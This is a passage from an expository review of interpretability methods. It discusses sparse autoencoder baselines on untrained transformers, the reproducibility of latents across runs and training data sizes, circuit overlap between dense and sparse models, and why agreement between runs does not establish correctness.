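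Forcing a model to be sparse could therefore remove both interference and many small, useful effects. Losing the useful effects would help explain why sparse models perform worse. But we can't apply these percentages directly to weight-sparse training, because each virtual weight is a product of several parameters and can't be removed by changing just one of them. A model trained to be sparse can also reorganise, for example by giving a group of tokens its own neuron and sending their shared effects through it. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a much sparser description of their model too. Their transcoder had several polysemantic latents, so some of the density may come from the description rather than the model.

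### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

The random SAE baselines used a trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. We can also do the reverse and fit an ordinary SAE to a transformer whose weights are still random. That transformer can't have learned any concepts, so a score that measures learned concepts should be much lower for it than for a trained one.

Automated interpretability scores often fail the comparison with untrained networks. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAEs on trained and random transformers received similar average scores in several settings. They conclude that such scores do not necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure that exists without training.

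Some of that structure probably comes from the text. Each token enters the transformer as its own vector, and random layers can transform these vectors without erasing the differences between them. An SAE might then learn a latent for "Tuesday". The description "active on the word Tuesday" would predict its activations accurately, even though the untrained network hasn't learned to use the word for anything. Words also have roughly the sparse structure that SAEs are trained to find, since any one word is absent from most of the text.

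Some latents clearly capture features learned in training, but an average over thousands of latents can hide them among the many that simply detect tokens. A better comparison would match latents by complexity, or count only those that can't be described by just a list of tokens.

Networks built to have few active neurons need the same control. In an untrained layer of 8,192 random neurons that keeps only the eight largest activations for each token, many neurons would respond only to the few tokens whose vectors happened to align with their random weights. Short descriptions might therefore predict their activations better than they do in an untrained dense layer. This could explain some of the higher scores for trained sparse layers. To find out how much, we'd compare how far training improves the scores of sparse and dense networks, each measured against its own untrained version.

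### Features and circuits across runs

If a method recovers variables that are really in a network, we'd hope to get the same ones when we run it again. For SAEs, a strict test pairs the latents of two dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied this test to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Fewer than 2% of the latents were shared across three random seeds. Penalizing the squared size of the SAE's weights raised this to about 35% of the latents that survived, but with 40 latents active per input, the number that survived fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If 35% of those are shared, that is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 before, so the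 number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that starting with a smaller dictionary would have had much the same effect.

Dictionary size determines how finely an SAE divides a concept, since a larger dictionary may split one latent into several. The sparsity level can affect how many true features the SAE recovers. In a synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 planted features with 20 active latents, but only 23.4% with 50.

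The amount of training data has a large effect that other measures can miss. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs that had seen 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference that had seen 500 million. These are the percentages of latents on Gemma-2-2B with a counterpart in the reference:

| Tokens | BatchTopK: both pairings agree | BatchTopK: strictly shared | ReLU: both pairings agree | ReLU: strictly shared |
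|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens and barely improved after 25 million. Agreement between the two pairings isn't enough to show that the latents mean the same thing. One such pair, with moderate similarity, consisted of a latent for medical words and one for mathematical expressions and code.

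These comparisons varied the data rather than the seed. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both latents have the same position in their respective dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, runs that start from different random weights might agree less than those in the table.

Some disagreement between runs may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and fell into groups that covered the same small subspaces in each run. Two dictionaries can disagree like this if they describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, as with the rotated factors of the disc. The plane is then reproducible, but we have no reason to treat either pair of axes as the network's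 own.

Circuits have similar problems, even beyond the pruning runs that found opposite pronoun rules. In July 2026, Sheng and Fu compared circuits for logical proofs in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights forced to zero. They listed the ten strongest items in each circuit and calculated

overlap = items on both lists / items on either list

Two lists of ten that share five items have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16 on problems that both models solved, almost the same as for random lists. For attention heads it was 0.67, but this is not strong evidence of a shared circuit, because many heads had equal scores and the procedure broke ties by position in the model. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

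The models could work in similar ways despite the low figure for attention heads. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what a transformer computes, so we shouldn't expect separately trained models to use the same numbered heads for the same job. The groups of connections don't have this problem, because they depend on the layer and type of component, not its number. But comparing the groups may still miss similarities in function. In one example, the dense and sparse models used different components but followed the same broad path, in which attention selected information from earlier tokens and later neurons raised the score for the right proof step.

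Extracting a circuit from the same model twice gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random circuits of the same size. The ranking of connections was more reproducible, relative to chance, than the selection of connections.

### Agreement and truth

A method that finds the complete set of a network's variables must give consistent answers across runs, but incomplete lists can differ without being wrong. Suppose a layer has 16,000 features and two SAEs each find a random 4,000 of them. They would share only about 1,000, even though every latent in each dictionary is correct. Low agreement therefore clearly indicates failure only when we know the dictionaries should contain the same features.

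High agreement between runs doesn't show that their answers are right. The runs usually share their data, architecture and penalty, and if these favour a false answer, it will tend to appear every time. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence alone doesn't validate our interpretation of a latent.

The same applies to sparse training. If we trained the coin network ten times under a sparsity penalty and always found "a without b", we would learn that the penalty reliably produces this result, but the dense network would still count how many coins show 1. Agreement between a sparse and a dense network is more informative than agreement between ten sparse ones, unless bridge training produced it.

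Interventions can reveal some errors that every run repeats. Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's direction to a model's activations and asked another language model whether the text moved towards the concept in the latent's description. It did in only 13.0% of trials with the more reproducible SAE and 6.3% with the ordinary one. The comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the more reproducible SAE, because they had no valid description.
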